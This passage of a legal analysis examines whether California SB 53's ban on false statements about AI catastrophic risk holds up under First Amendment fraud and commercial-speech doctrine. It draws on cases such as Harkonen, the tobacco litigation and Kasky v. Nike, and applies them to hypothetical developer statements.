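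The Illinois courts dismissed the fraud claims before trial because the Supreme Court had struck down three laws on fundraising costs. The village ordinance in *Schaumburg* (1980) barred charities from soliciting unless they spent at least 75% of their receipts on their charitable purpose. The Maryland law in *Munson* (1984) set a similar limit but allowed waivers. The North Carolina law in *Riley* (1988) prohibited "unreasonable" fees, presumed that fees above 35% were unreasonable, and made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of past donations had reached charity.

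Those laws failed because high costs are a poor measure of fraud. A group that campaigns against drunk driving may spend most of its money on telephone calls, but the calls spread its message. Small and unpopular charities may also have to spend more to find each donor. Under these laws, a fundraiser that had told the truth could still be liable.

The Supreme Court unanimously let the Illinois case go ahead. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion distinguished a broad rule against expensive fundraising from a suit over particular lies. Illinois could sue because the fundraisers had allegedly made misleading statements designed to deceive donors. Failing to volunteer the size of their fee would not have been enough. There had been no trial, so the Court did not decide whether they had committed fraud.

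Ginsburg relied heavily on how much Illinois law required the state to prove. Besides showing that the fundraisers had made a false representation of a material fact, the Attorney General had to show that they knew it was false, intended to mislead donors and succeeded. The proof had to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases. Ginsburg gave particular weight to the state bearing "the full burden of proof", and added that appeals courts could provide a further safeguard by reviewing findings of fraud independently.

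The Court did not decide whether a state must prove something like actual malice in every case of charitable deception, a question that matters a good deal for SB 53. Illinois argued that a state should not have to, but Ginsburg explained in a footnote that the Court did not need to decide because Illinois had alleged that these fundraisers knew their statements were false. Under *Madigan*, a state may therefore punish knowing deception, but it is uncertain what lesser mental state, if any, would be enough.

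Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, wrote separately that if the callers had said only that donations would go to charitable purposes, keeping 85% would not by itself have made that statement fraudulent. An AI developer could similarly argue that spending little on safety does not necessarily make a vague promise to "take safety seriously" a fraud.

### Is the false-statement clause a fraud law?

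California's clause shares the first two elements of fraud but few of the others.

| What the government must prove | Common-law fraud | Mail and wire fraud | False-statement clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading representation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Materiality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge or recklessness | Yes | Yes | No, but there is a good-faith exemption |
| Intent to deceive | Yes | Yes | No |
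| Aim of obtaining money or property | Not as a separate element | Yes | No |
| Reliance | Yes | No | No |
| Injury | Yes | No | No |

A developer would therefore argue that the clause resembles a fraud law but is not one. It could cite *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which Judge Mendez refused to treat California's deepfake law as a fraud law because it required neither reliance nor injury. It could also cite *Riley*, in which the Court objected to making fundraisers prove case by case that their fees were reasonable. SB 53's exemption depends on whether a false statement was reasonable, and a court might expect the developer to prove that it was. The analogy to *Riley* is imperfect because North Carolina's law could penalize a truthful fundraiser, while SB 53 applies only to materially false or misleading statements.

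California's best reply is that regulators have long punished deception without proof that anyone was deceived. Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission Act has prohibited deceptive business practices, and the commission does not have to find a customer who believed the claim or show that the company meant to mislead. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not have to prove that investors relied on a false statement or lost money. Under one provision on the sale of securities, it needs to prove only negligence, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). Private plaintiffs must prove a loss because they seek compensation, whereas a regulator is trying to stop the deception before people lose anything.

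That reply largely answers the argument that the First Amendment requires reliance and injury. If it did, the wire fraud statute would be constitutionally doubtful too. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors need not even show that the defendant meant to cause a financial loss. Mendez's reasoning seems too broad on this point.

The reply is weaker on intent and setting. The wire fraud statute does not require injury, but it does require intent to defraud. The trade and securities laws can apply without intent, but only to people doing business with customers or investors. The false-statement clause has neither limit. It would let California fine a developer for a careless error in a research paper that the company never used to sell anything, and it is hard to find a traditional fraud law that goes that far.

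California could still use the clause against conduct that meets the full definition of fraud. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) has a severability section, which preserves a provision's valid applications if a court strikes down others. A court might allow a fine for a deliberate lie to customers without deciding whether the state could also punish a careless researcher.

### The drug trial and the press release

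A fraud case over an AI safety claim would probably involve a statement to the public, more like a press release than a telephone call to a donor. A criminal case against W. Scott Harkonen, chief executive of the drug company InterMune, tested how fraud law applies to a corporate press release.

In 2002 InterMune received the results of a large trial of its drug Actimmune as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease. The trial had missed its primary endpoint, the main measure of success, which researchers choose before they see the data. Harkonen then had the data analyzed in other ways. Deaths appeared much less common among patients with mild to moderate disease, but this was a post-hoc finding, meaning the subgroup was picked out after the results were in. Anyone who divides data in enough ways is likely to find a group in which the drug seems, by chance, to work.

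The company announced in a press release that the trial demonstrated a survival benefit, with a 70% reduction in deaths in that subgroup. LexBlog's *A Press Release Cautionary Tale* (2013) notes that the Food and Drug Administration had already told InterMune that the data were insufficient to support this use of the drug. InterMune sent the release to doctors as well as journalists.

A jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud in 2009. His sentence was three years of probation, six months of home detention, community service and a $20,000 fine (Walsh 2013, *First Amendment Argument Fails in Appeal of Wire Fraud Conviction*).

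There was strong evidence that Harkonen knew the press release was misleading. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. W. Harkonen* (2013), which upheld his conviction, nearly everyone involved in the clinical trial who testified said that the release misrepresented its results. Harkonen kept InterMune's clinical staff from seeing the release before publication, and berated the head of a communications firm for showing a draft to the company's vice president of regulatory affairs. He said he would "cut that data and slice it" until he got the results he wanted, and he had a clear financial reason to want a positive result.

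Harkonen argued that the First Amendment protects scientific debate. The Ninth Circuit answered that a genuine debate is by definition not fraud, and that the jury had found an intent to defraud. It also rejected the argument that a statement must be literally false to be fraudulent. Harkonen was at fault for how he presented the analysis, not for carrying it out. InterMune's former head of biostatistics testified that post-hoc analyses can be good science because they suggest ideas for later studies. But he said he "winced" at the release because it overstated how conclusive the results were.

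Prosecutors did not have to show that the release had harmed a patient, only that it could influence doctors or patients. At sentencing, the trial judge could not identify a victim and thought some patients might have benefited from the drug.

The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and President Trump pardoned Harkonen in January 2021. The government also described the release narrowly when it asked the Supreme Court not to hear the case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2013) called it a release "intended to promote potential commercial uses of a drug", which ties the conviction to selling. The case also does not threaten accurate marketing. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit's Harkonen Decision Does Not Undermine Recent Second Circuit Precedent* contrasts it with *United States v. Caronia* (2012), in which the Second Circuit protected truthful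 promotion of an approved drug for an unapproved use.

The closest AI equivalent would be a developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities in a dozen ways, gets several alarming results and announces only the one that looks safe. *Harkonen* suggests that the announcement could be fraud if executives hid the other results to attract customers, even if every number in it was correct.

### Fifty years of tobacco statements

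The federal government's case against the major tobacco companies came closer to treating an entire public campaign as fraud. The government sued in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which targets organized crime but also allows civil suits against businesses that commit a pattern of crimes, including mail and wire fraud.

Tobacco company executives met in 1953 to plan a joint response to fears about smoking. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers nationwide, saying they believed their products were not injurious to health. According to the Justice Department's later Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the industry maintained for more than 40 years that the link between smoking and disease was an open question. Companies also denied that nicotine was addictive, and one chief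 executive compared attachment to cigarettes with attachment to Gummi Bears.

The tobacco companies' own records contradicted their public claims. When the Frank Statement appeared, the companies had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke. An official of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations arm, warned its president in writing that a court might find they were making false statements to sell cigarettes. After a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had knowingly deceived smokers for financial gain.

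In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of the ruling against the cigarette companies. It required proof that a reasonable buyer would have thought the subject of a false statement important, but not that any particular person had bought cigarettes because of the statement. The companies argued that their denials could not matter because the public already knew smoking was dangerous. The court replied that the question was whether buyers cared about the subject, not whether they believed the companies.

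The first of the companies' two First Amendment arguments was that their statements were opinions in a scientific debate. They pointed out that scientists had reached no consensus on secondhand smoke until 1986, and that some still had doubts afterward. The court thought this was irrelevant, because a company can commit fraud by denying something it privately knows, whatever other scientists believe at the time. Philip Morris had such knowledge. In 1980, one of its scientists reviewed a study showing that secondhand smoke damaged nonsmokers' airways and found "little to criticize."

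The other argument relied on the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which protects efforts to persuade the government. The D.C. Circuit held that the doctrine does not protect deliberate falsehoods, and that the companies had aimed the statements at consumers anyway. It added that the companies would have had a better argument if their false statements had not been deliberate.

Kessler's remedies included an order to publish corrective statements. A later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, lists the subjects the statements had to cover, including the health effects of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine. RICO did not allow the court to confiscate past profits, so the case is not a direct precedent for fining a company over what it has already said.

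*Philip Morris* is the best precedent for California if a developer publicly denies a danger that its own research has confirmed. It shows that scientific controversy does not excuse such a company, and that a message to millions of people can be as fraudulent as a message to one. But the government won with decades of internal documents and proof of intent to deceive. The false-statement clause would let California win with much less, and *Philip Morris* offers little help in those cases.

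### Should fraud on the public count as fraud?

The tobacco companies considered the ruling dangerous. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), R.J. Reynolds told the Supreme Court that the ruling had extended the fraud statutes to speech about public policy "for the first time ever." The Department of Justice replied that the companies were really disputing Kessler's findings of fact, which they had chosen not to challenge on appeal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

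The companies' complaint has some force, because a customer who hears a lie about a car is in a different position from a citizen who hears a lie about a public controversy. The constitutional scholar Robert Post argued in *Democracy, Expertise, and Academic Freedom* (2012) that people in public debate must be free to dispute even what experts regard as established. On that view, the state may police misleading advertisements because the law protects advertising mainly for the information it gives consumers. This distinction is hard to apply to tobacco or AI because a company can influence a public debate and reassure its customers with the same sentence.

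Other scholars think fraud law is too narrow. In *The Price of Disinformation*, Henricksen (2025) argues that it focuses on lies told to particular people and mostly ignores lies told to the public, even though public campaigns by the tobacco, opioid, lead and sugar industries, among others, have done enormous harm. Henricksen (2021) had earlier proposed civil remedies against people who purposely or recklessly mislead the public for gain.

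These arguments may appeal to California, whose working group compared AI companies to tobacco companies. But Henricksen's 2021 proposal would not justify all of SB 53's clause, because the proposal would still require proof of gain and of at least recklessness. Henricksen and Betz, though sympathetic to such a law, acknowledge in *The Stolen Election Lie* that a workable rule against fraud on the public "poses significant challenges."

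Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust officials to decide which public lies to punish. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Distrust, Negative First Amendment Theory, and the Regulation of Lies* treats distrust of officials as a useful safeguard, but argues that it needs limits because otherwise it would always count against regulation. The elements of fraud may provide one, because an Attorney General who must prove that a company knowingly lied to sell its product has less room to punish an unwelcome opinion.

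### Lies told to the government

Lies told to a state's own officials interfere with the work of government, which gives the state a separate reason to punish such lies. Kennedy accepted this reason in *Alvarez*.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law makes the summaries confidential, limits access to staff with a specific need, and exempts them from public records requests.

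The false-statement clause appears to cover these summaries, since it applies to statements about catastrophic risk and does not require publication. The clause is probably safest from a First Amendment challenge when applied to them. Outside experts are not allowed to read the summaries, so they cannot correct a lie through counterspeech, the remedy Kennedy preferred in *Alvarez*. Punishing a lie in a confidential filing also does little to inhibit public debate.

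Whether a state may punish carelessness is a harder question, even here. The federal statute on lying to officials requires a knowing and willful falsehood, whereas SB 53 allows a fine for a statement that was honest but unreasonable. But governments commonly impose civil penalties for careless filings, as the federal tax code does when taxpayers underpay because of negligence. A court would probably let California do something similar for a required risk summary.

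Testimony to legislators raises a different problem, because a witness may be reporting facts and lobbying at the same time. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads ran a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to the campaign, even though it was deceptive, because its purpose was to influence legislation. Congress has also limited the federal false-statement law, which in legislative matters covers only administrative filings and authorized investigations.

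The tobacco litigation did not settle whether deliberately false testimony to Congress can count toward liability for fraud. Judge Kessler excluded six instances of testimony to Congress from the racketeering case because of the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine. The D.C. Circuit said that neither the doctrine nor the First Amendment protects deliberate misrepresentation, which suggests that she could have counted the testimony. But the court did not decide whether she was right to exclude it, because there was plenty of other evidence.

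### Statements A, B and D

Statement A, the claim on a sales page that a model cannot give expert-level help with biological weapons, is fraud if the company knows it is false and posts it to win customers. But the people most at risk from a biological weapon are not the people buying the model, and a customer who wants help writing emails may lose nothing. The tobacco companies' statements about secondhand smoke raised a similar issue, and the D.C. Circuit considered them material because smokers care about the danger to their friends and families. The claim may also matter to business customers because they worry about liability if someone misuses a product built on the model. If the developer made the claim honestly after sloppy testing, it is not fraud, and California would have to defend a fine on other grounds.

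In Statement B, a company claims in its system card that it completed every safeguard test its framework requires. This too is fraud if the company knowingly used the false claim to sell the model or attract investors. The company could respond that it published the card only because SB 53 required it to. That would weaken the fraud case, but it would also make the statement resemble a false official filing. The resemblance is not exact, since the company publishes the card rather than submitting it to an agency. Still, the state requires this disclosure partly to oversee the company, and a false account of the tests defeats that purpose.

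Statement D, the testimony that the company has never lost control of a model in testing, is usually not fraud in the ordinary sense. The company may hope for lighter regulation, but in *Kelly v. United States* (2020) the Supreme Court held that a scheme to alter a regulatory decision is not a scheme to obtain property. California would do better to treat the statement as a lie to officials. Its case would be strongest if the witness knew of a loss of control and was either under oath or answering a direct question in an investigation. If an executive said the same thing while arguing against a bill, without having checked with the testing team, the company could plausibly claim protection for an honest mistake made while petitioning the government.

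## Whether public safety claims are commercial speech

A developer that makes a false safety claim honestly but carelessly has not committed fraud. California's best argument for fining it would be that the claim was commercial speech. Under *Central Hudson*, a state may forbid commercial messages that are "more likely to deceive the public than to inform it", even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone and no customer lost money. If the company made the same claim in a public debate, the First Amendment might fully protect it, even though it was false.

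### Why advertisers may not mislead

The Supreme Court gave ordinary advertising First Amendment protection in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), when it struck down a ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs. In a footnote, it explained why states could still punish false advertisements. A seller can check a claim about its own product more easily than a newspaper can check a story. And because companies must advertise to make money, the risk of a penalty is unlikely to silence them.

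Commercial speech gets less First Amendment protection partly because the speaker can verify it and because the need to sell makes it hard to deter. Both reasons apply to a developer's report of which safeguard tests it ran. They apply poorly to a forecast of catastrophe, because nobody can check the forecast and a company that fears a fine can stop making forecasts and still sell its model.

The Court also distinguishes inherently misleading speech from potentially misleading speech. In *In re R.M.J.* (1982), Missouri had reprimanded a lawyer whose advertisements departed from the state's approved wording, for example by offering "personal injury" work instead of "tort law". Missouri had no evidence that the wording misled anyone, and the Court unanimously ruled for the lawyer. It held that a state may prohibit advertising that is inherently misleading or has misled people in practice, but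 may not completely ban potentially misleading information if the advertiser could present it without deceiving anyone, such as by adding an explanation.

Suppose a developer truthfully advertises that outside experts tested its model. Some readers will assume that the experts found the model safe. Under *R.M.J.*, California could probably require the company to summarize the experts' findings too, but it could not ban all mention of outside testing. SB 53 penalizes particular misleading statements and does not ban any topic, so the distinction matters mainly for claims that would mislead only some readers.

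### Recognizing a commercial message

The narrowest definition of commercial speech covers only speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction", such as a price list. It excludes much of what companies publish, because they often describe themselves and their products without making an offer.

Courts usually turn to *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) in these less obvious cases. Youngs, a condom manufacturer, wanted to mail pamphlets despite a federal ban on mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives. One pamphlet, "Plain Talk about Venereal Disease", discussed condoms in general and mentioned Youngs only at the bottom of the last page. The Supreme Court noted that the pamphlets referred to a product, that Youngs had an economic motive for mailing them, and that Youngs conceded they were advertisements. No single factor was enough, but together they strongly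 supported treating the pamphlets as commercial speech.

The Court added that speech can be commercial without having all three features. It also held that an advertiser does not gain full protection by linking its product to a public debate, since the company can comment on the debate separately. Youngs still won, because the ban kept truthful information from people and failed the *Central Hudson* test.

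Regulators have also taken action against advertisements about disputed science. In the 1970s, the egg industry formed the National Commission on Egg Nutrition to counter warnings about cholesterol. Its newspaper advertisements claimed there was no scientific evidence that eating eggs increased the risk of heart disease. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the group to stop, and in 1977 the Seventh Circuit upheld most of the order. The group could argue that the evidence was weak but could not tell customers that there was none.

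A harder case arose in 1985, when R.J. Reynolds ran a paid newspaper essay called "Of Cigarettes and Science". The essay discussed a large study of heart disease without promoting a brand or quoting a price. An FTC administrative law judge dismissed the agency's complaint, treating the essay as an editorial. The commission reinstated the complaint in 1988, reasoning that a paid message about the health effects of a company's own product could be commercial speech, and Reynolds later settled. An AI company that buys a newspaper page to argue that its critics exaggerate the danger could face the same argument.

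Courts give a mixed message full protection if its commercial and noncommercial parts are "inextricably intertwined". The Supreme Court relied on that rule in *Riley*, the North Carolina fundraising case, because the state had forced fundraisers to insert financial disclosures into their appeals for a cause. It refused to apply the rule in *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), where a company sold housewares at parties in college dormitories. Its representatives also taught students about running a home, but "no law of man or of nature" required them to combine the lessons with a sales pitch.

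### Nike's replies to its critics

*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) is the closest precedent for a dispute over an AI company's public statements. In 1996 and 1997, critics accused Nike's contractors in China, Vietnam and Indonesia of underpaying and abusing workers and exposing them to toxic chemicals. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said its contractors obeyed local wage and safety laws and workers earned on average twice the local minimum wage. It also hired Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, to review factory conditions, and publicized his favorable report in full-page newspaper advertisements. But a leaked audit that Nike had commissioned from Ernst & Young had found dangerous levels of chemicals in a Vietnamese factory.

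Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike under California's laws against unfair competition and false advertising. He did not claim to have bought shoes because of Nike's statements, but California then let anyone bring such a suit on the public's behalf. The lower courts dismissed the case because they thought the First Amendment fully protected Nike's statements in a public controversy.

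The California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. Justice Joyce Kennard's majority opinion told courts to consider the speaker, the audience and the content when deciding whether a law against commercial deception applies to a statement. A commercial speaker usually makes or sells something, or speaks for a business that does. The intended audience is usually customers, or people such as reporters who are likely to repeat the message to customers. The content consists of factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations, made to promote sales.

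Nike satisfied all three elements. Universities were major buyers of its sportswear, and one of its letters urged shoppers to remember its record on factory conditions. Kennard read *Bolger*'s reference to a product broadly, to include how a company makes it. She also thought Nike could readily check its claims about wages and conditions in its contractors' factories.

The majority limited its ruling to factual claims. Nike's views on globalization, or on how much responsibility American companies should take for foreign factories, remained fully protected. Kennard did not consider these views inextricably intertwined with the factual claims, because Nike could have discussed policy without misdescribing its factories.

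Justice Ming Chin objected in dissent that Nike, unlike its critics, could not make honest mistakes freely. He called handicapping one side of a worldwide debate "both ill considered and unconstitutional". Justice Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting separately, thought Nike could not answer its critics without describing its own factories. She also attacked the category of commercial speech itself, writing that the US Supreme Court had created it "like a wizard trained at Hogwarts".

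Chin's complaint about fairness has some merit, but it is weaker when one side has all the records. Nike could send an inspector, while a critic had to rely on leaks and interviews. The imbalance is probably greater in AI, because outsiders can rarely see a developer's internal tests.

The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but, after hearing argument, dismissed the case in June 2003 without deciding it. Justice John Paul Stevens explained that the state courts had not reached a final judgment, that the parties' standing was in doubt, and that the Court should not decide such new questions prematurely. He described Nike's statements as a mix of commercial speech, noncommercial speech and public debate. He also left open whether a company that makes false statements about itself should get the protection speakers have for honest mistakes about public figures, or whether courts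 should presume that it "knows where the truth lies". An SB 53 case against a developer that carelessly made a false statement would raise the same question.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wanted to decide the case and thought California would probably lose. He focused on Nike's letter to university presidents, which did not look like an advertisement or offer anything for sale. He was especially troubled that a private citizen who had suffered no injury could sue. That objection does not apply to SB 53, which only the Attorney General can enforce.

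Nike settled in September 2003 by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

*Kasky* therefore still binds California courts, where the Attorney General would most likely bring an SB 53 case. A developer that wanted to block the clause would probably sue first in federal court, where Ninth Circuit precedent controls and *Kasky* is only persuasive. The choice of court could matter a good deal for statements made in an interview or press release. The developer could also argue that *Kasky* does not apply, because Kennard wrote her test for laws against commercial deception and SB 53 is not limited to commerce.

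### Free services and paid rankings

*First Resort v. Herrera* (2017) suggests that a developer's claims about an AI model can be commercial speech even when people use the model for free. First Resort, an anti-abortion nonprofit in San Francisco, offered free pregnancy tests and counseling and paid for advertisements that appeared when people searched online for abortion. A city ordinance prohibited centers like First Resort from making untrue or misleading statements about their services. The Ninth Circuit held that the advertisements were commercial speech even though clients paid nothing, because they offered a valuable service and attracting clients helped First Resort raise money.

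The ordinance, which the Ninth Circuit upheld, is one of the better precedents for California's false-statement clause. It applied to a single subject and covered statements that a center should have known, with reasonable care, were misleading. But it applied only to centers that were trying to provide the services they described, so it was more closely tied to advertising than SB 53 is.

*Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021) concerned a guide to nutritional supplements that its publisher presented as independent. Ariix, a supplement maker, alleged that the publisher had secretly taken money from a rival and ranked that rival's products first. Although the guide looked like a consumer reference book rather than an advertisement, a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that it could be commercial speech if the allegations were true, because the publisher would then have written it mainly to get paid.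 The court also held that the ratings were opinions, but that the claim of independence was a factual statement that could be false.

The panel's focus on the publisher's main motive protects ordinary speakers, since newspapers and authors also hope to make money, but it makes the test hard to apply to an AI developer. An executive who calls a model safe may want to reassure customers, influence Congress and recruit researchers at once. *Ariix* would be most useful to California if a developer secretly paid for a supposedly independent safety evaluation and then publicized the results.

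### Disclosure rulings since 2024

The newest rulings on what counts as commercial speech concern laws that force companies to publish information. The courts have had to classify the required speech before deciding the separate constitutional question of whether a state may compel it. Their classifications affect what California can argue about a system card.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) favors developers. A California law required social media companies to report how they handled several kinds of harmful content. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the reports were not commercial speech because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, companies had to address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" such as hate speech and misinformation. The panel suggested that it might treat a law differently if it only required companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

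Sokhansanj and Arnold note that in another 2024 case, the same court refused to treat reports on the risks that online services pose to children as commercial speech. Companies had to give opinions in those reports on what might harm children, and they had to reduce that risk. A developer could argue that assessing catastrophic risk calls for a similar kind of opinion.

Judge Bernal's March 2026 ruling in *xAI v. Bonta* supports a broader view of commercial speech. Bernal relied on Ninth Circuit cases that had treated a disclosure as commercial when it informed people about an "actual or potential" transaction, even though it did not propose one. He gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, which reproduces much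 of the decision. Some people might use the training data summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, but Bernal regarded that as only one of many reasons for comparing products.

By that reasoning, a customer deciding whether to build a product on a model might want to know whether the developer finished its safeguard tests. Bernal's ruling is preliminary, and xAI has appealed it (No. 26-1591). In its July brief, California called the training-data summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief, which argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

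xAI has proposed a much narrower approach. Its complaint, as Sokhansanj explains in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), would confine the most lenient test for disclosure laws to rules that prevent deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a transaction. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers supporting California expect it to win but fear that a broad loss would endanger SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Such a loss would mainly threaten the parts of those laws that require disclosure. It would also weaken California's argument that a lie in a system card is commercial speech, although it would probably not affect a lie on a sales page.

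On November 18, 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal. Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that the court had not published a decision by November 28.

While that appeal was pending, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on November 9, 2026. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires reports on how climate change could affect their finances. A divided panel sorted the required speech into three groups:

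| Required disclosure | Classification | The majority's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | Commercial | Facts about the company that matter to investors |
| Emissions elsewhere in its supply chain and from use of its products | Not commercial | Mostly concerns what other people do |
| Financial risks from climate change | Not commercial | Calls for predictions and value judgments |

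The majority compared the first group to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). It thought higher emissions might signal lower returns to an investor. This helps California because it means a disclosure can be commercial even if it is aimed at investors rather than customers.

The ruling on financial risk helps developers. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to predict legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their business plans. The court considered those judgments subjective and politically contested. At oral argument in January, the panel had explored the difference between standardized data and a "judgment-driven narrative", according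 to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*.

California also argued that its climate laws would prevent companies from misleading the public, but the court found too little evidence of that. According to Morrison Foerster, one of the state's examples was companies that used environmentally conscious branding while lobbying against climate legislation, and the court did not consider this inherently misleading. An AI company that advertises its commitment to safety while lobbying against safety laws could likewise argue that its conduct is not inherently misleading.

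California had earlier tried to avoid the classification problem by comparing climate reports to securities filings, which courts have traditionally let governments regulate with little First Amendment scrutiny. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rejected the comparison, partly because the climate laws applied to any company above a revenue threshold, even if it sold no securities to the public. SB 53 also uses a revenue threshold, so California should not expect a court to treat a system card like a securities filing.

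*Sanchez* is also a preliminary ruling, and WilmerHale expected the parties to seek further review. For now, it gives federal courts in California a fairly clear distinction between facts about a company's own operations and predictions about what might happen.

### Oil companies on climate change

Oil companies have a longer record of discussing their products' dangers in public. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes examined 187 ExxonMobil documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017). About 80% of the company's research papers and internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by humans, but 81% of its editorial-style newspaper advertisements expressed doubt. These advertisements often met only some of the *Bolger* factors. The company paid for the space and had a financial interest in the debate, but it often argued about energy policy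 without trying to sell a particular fuel.

States and cities have sued oil companies over such messages, usually under consumer protection laws. Massachusetts sued ExxonMobil in 2019, accusing it of deceiving investors and consumers, partly through advertisements that presented its fuels and motor oil as good for the environment. A trial judge allowed the case to proceed in 2021. In 2022 the state's highest court held that ExxonMobil could not use a law protecting people from suits over their petitions to government, because the law does not apply to suits by the Attorney General. The ruling left the boundary between advertising and public debate largely unsettled.

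Federal appeals courts have mostly ruled on whether these cases belong in state or federal court. In *City of Hoboken v. Chevron* (2022), oil companies argued that the suits belonged in federal court because they targeted speech on matters of public concern. The Third Circuit sent them back to state court, noting that state judges regularly handle libel and misrepresentation cases on such matters. A New York judge dismissed New York City's suit in 2025, partly because consumers already knew that fossil fuels contribute to climate change. That would be a weak defense for an AI developer, since customers usually cannot know what happened in its internal tests.

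Amanda Shanor and Sarah Light argue in *Greenwashing and the First Amendment* (2022) that misleading environmental marketing should not gain full protection merely because climate change is politically contested. They emphasize that the law protects commercial speech largely for its listeners, who need accurate information to decide what to buy or invest in. Their argument applies well to Statements A and B, because customers cannot easily check a developer's tests. It helps California less when the listeners are citizens weighing a policy, because they may benefit from hearing a forecast that most experts reject.

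### Placing the five statements

The *Bolger* factors give the following rough picture.

| Statement | Advertising format | Refers to a product | Economic motive | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sales page | Yes | Yes | Clear | Commercial |
| B: system card | Usually no | Yes | Disputed | Probably commercial |
| C: interview | No | Yes, in general terms | Mixed | Probably not commercial |
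| D: testimony | No | Not necessarily one on sale | Mostly political | Not commercial |
| E: research paper | No | Yes | Usually weak | Not commercial |

Statement A is commercial under every test. A developer that tells customers its model cannot give expert-level help with biological weapons is describing the product it wants them to use. The statement concerns what the model can do, which the developer can test for itself. That distinguishes it from the information about other people's emissions that *Sanchez* treated as noncommercial, even though a catastrophe would also depend on what a terrorist did.

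California has a good argument that Statement B is also commercial. Whether a developer completed its safeguard tests is a fact about its own operations, much like its emissions. Business customers read system cards when they choose a model, and under *First Resort* it does not matter that the cards are free. Reporters also summarize the cards for potential customers, which satisfies *Kasky*'s audience element.

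The developer could reply that SB 53 required it to publish the information, so it was obeying the law and not advertising. A system card is also partly a scientific report, and its readers include officials, academics and the company's critics. The developer could even invoke *Riley*, because SB 53 requires a transparency report to put test results alongside an assessment of catastrophic risk, whereas Nike chose to combine facts with policy arguments. That requirement could make the test results and the assessment inextricably intertwined.

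California probably has the stronger argument. A court can judge the sentence about completed tests without judging the risk assessment around it, and the court in *Sanchez* found that a mandatory report of operational facts was commercial speech despite the political controversy over climate change. California's argument is easier to make if the developer links to the card from its sales page or quotes it to customers. It would be much harder to make if the Ninth Circuit adopted xAI's narrow approach.

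The state would begin with *Kasky* to argue that Statement C is commercial speech. The chief executive works for a company that sells models, a reporter will repeat the estimate to customers, and appearing safe helps the company's business. An interview in the financial press shortly before the company sells shares would look especially commercial. If the executive did not believe the number, the state could add that the interview misrepresented the company's own assessment.

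But *Kasky* applies to factual claims about a company's business, and a one-in-a-thousand estimate is largely a prediction. *Sanchez* found similar predictions too subjective to be commercial speech. If the reporter asked the question as part of a discussion about whether governments should restrict AI, the answer would also be hard to separate from that policy debate. A court would therefore probably give Statement C full protection. The company would lose much of that protection if it put the same number in an advertisement, because *Bolger* does not let advertisers protect a sales message by adding a public issue.

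Statement D is even further from commercial speech because the executive is answering lawmakers, not customers. Testimony also raises issues about the right to petition the government. If a later advertisement quoted the testimony, California could still treat the advertisement as commercial speech.

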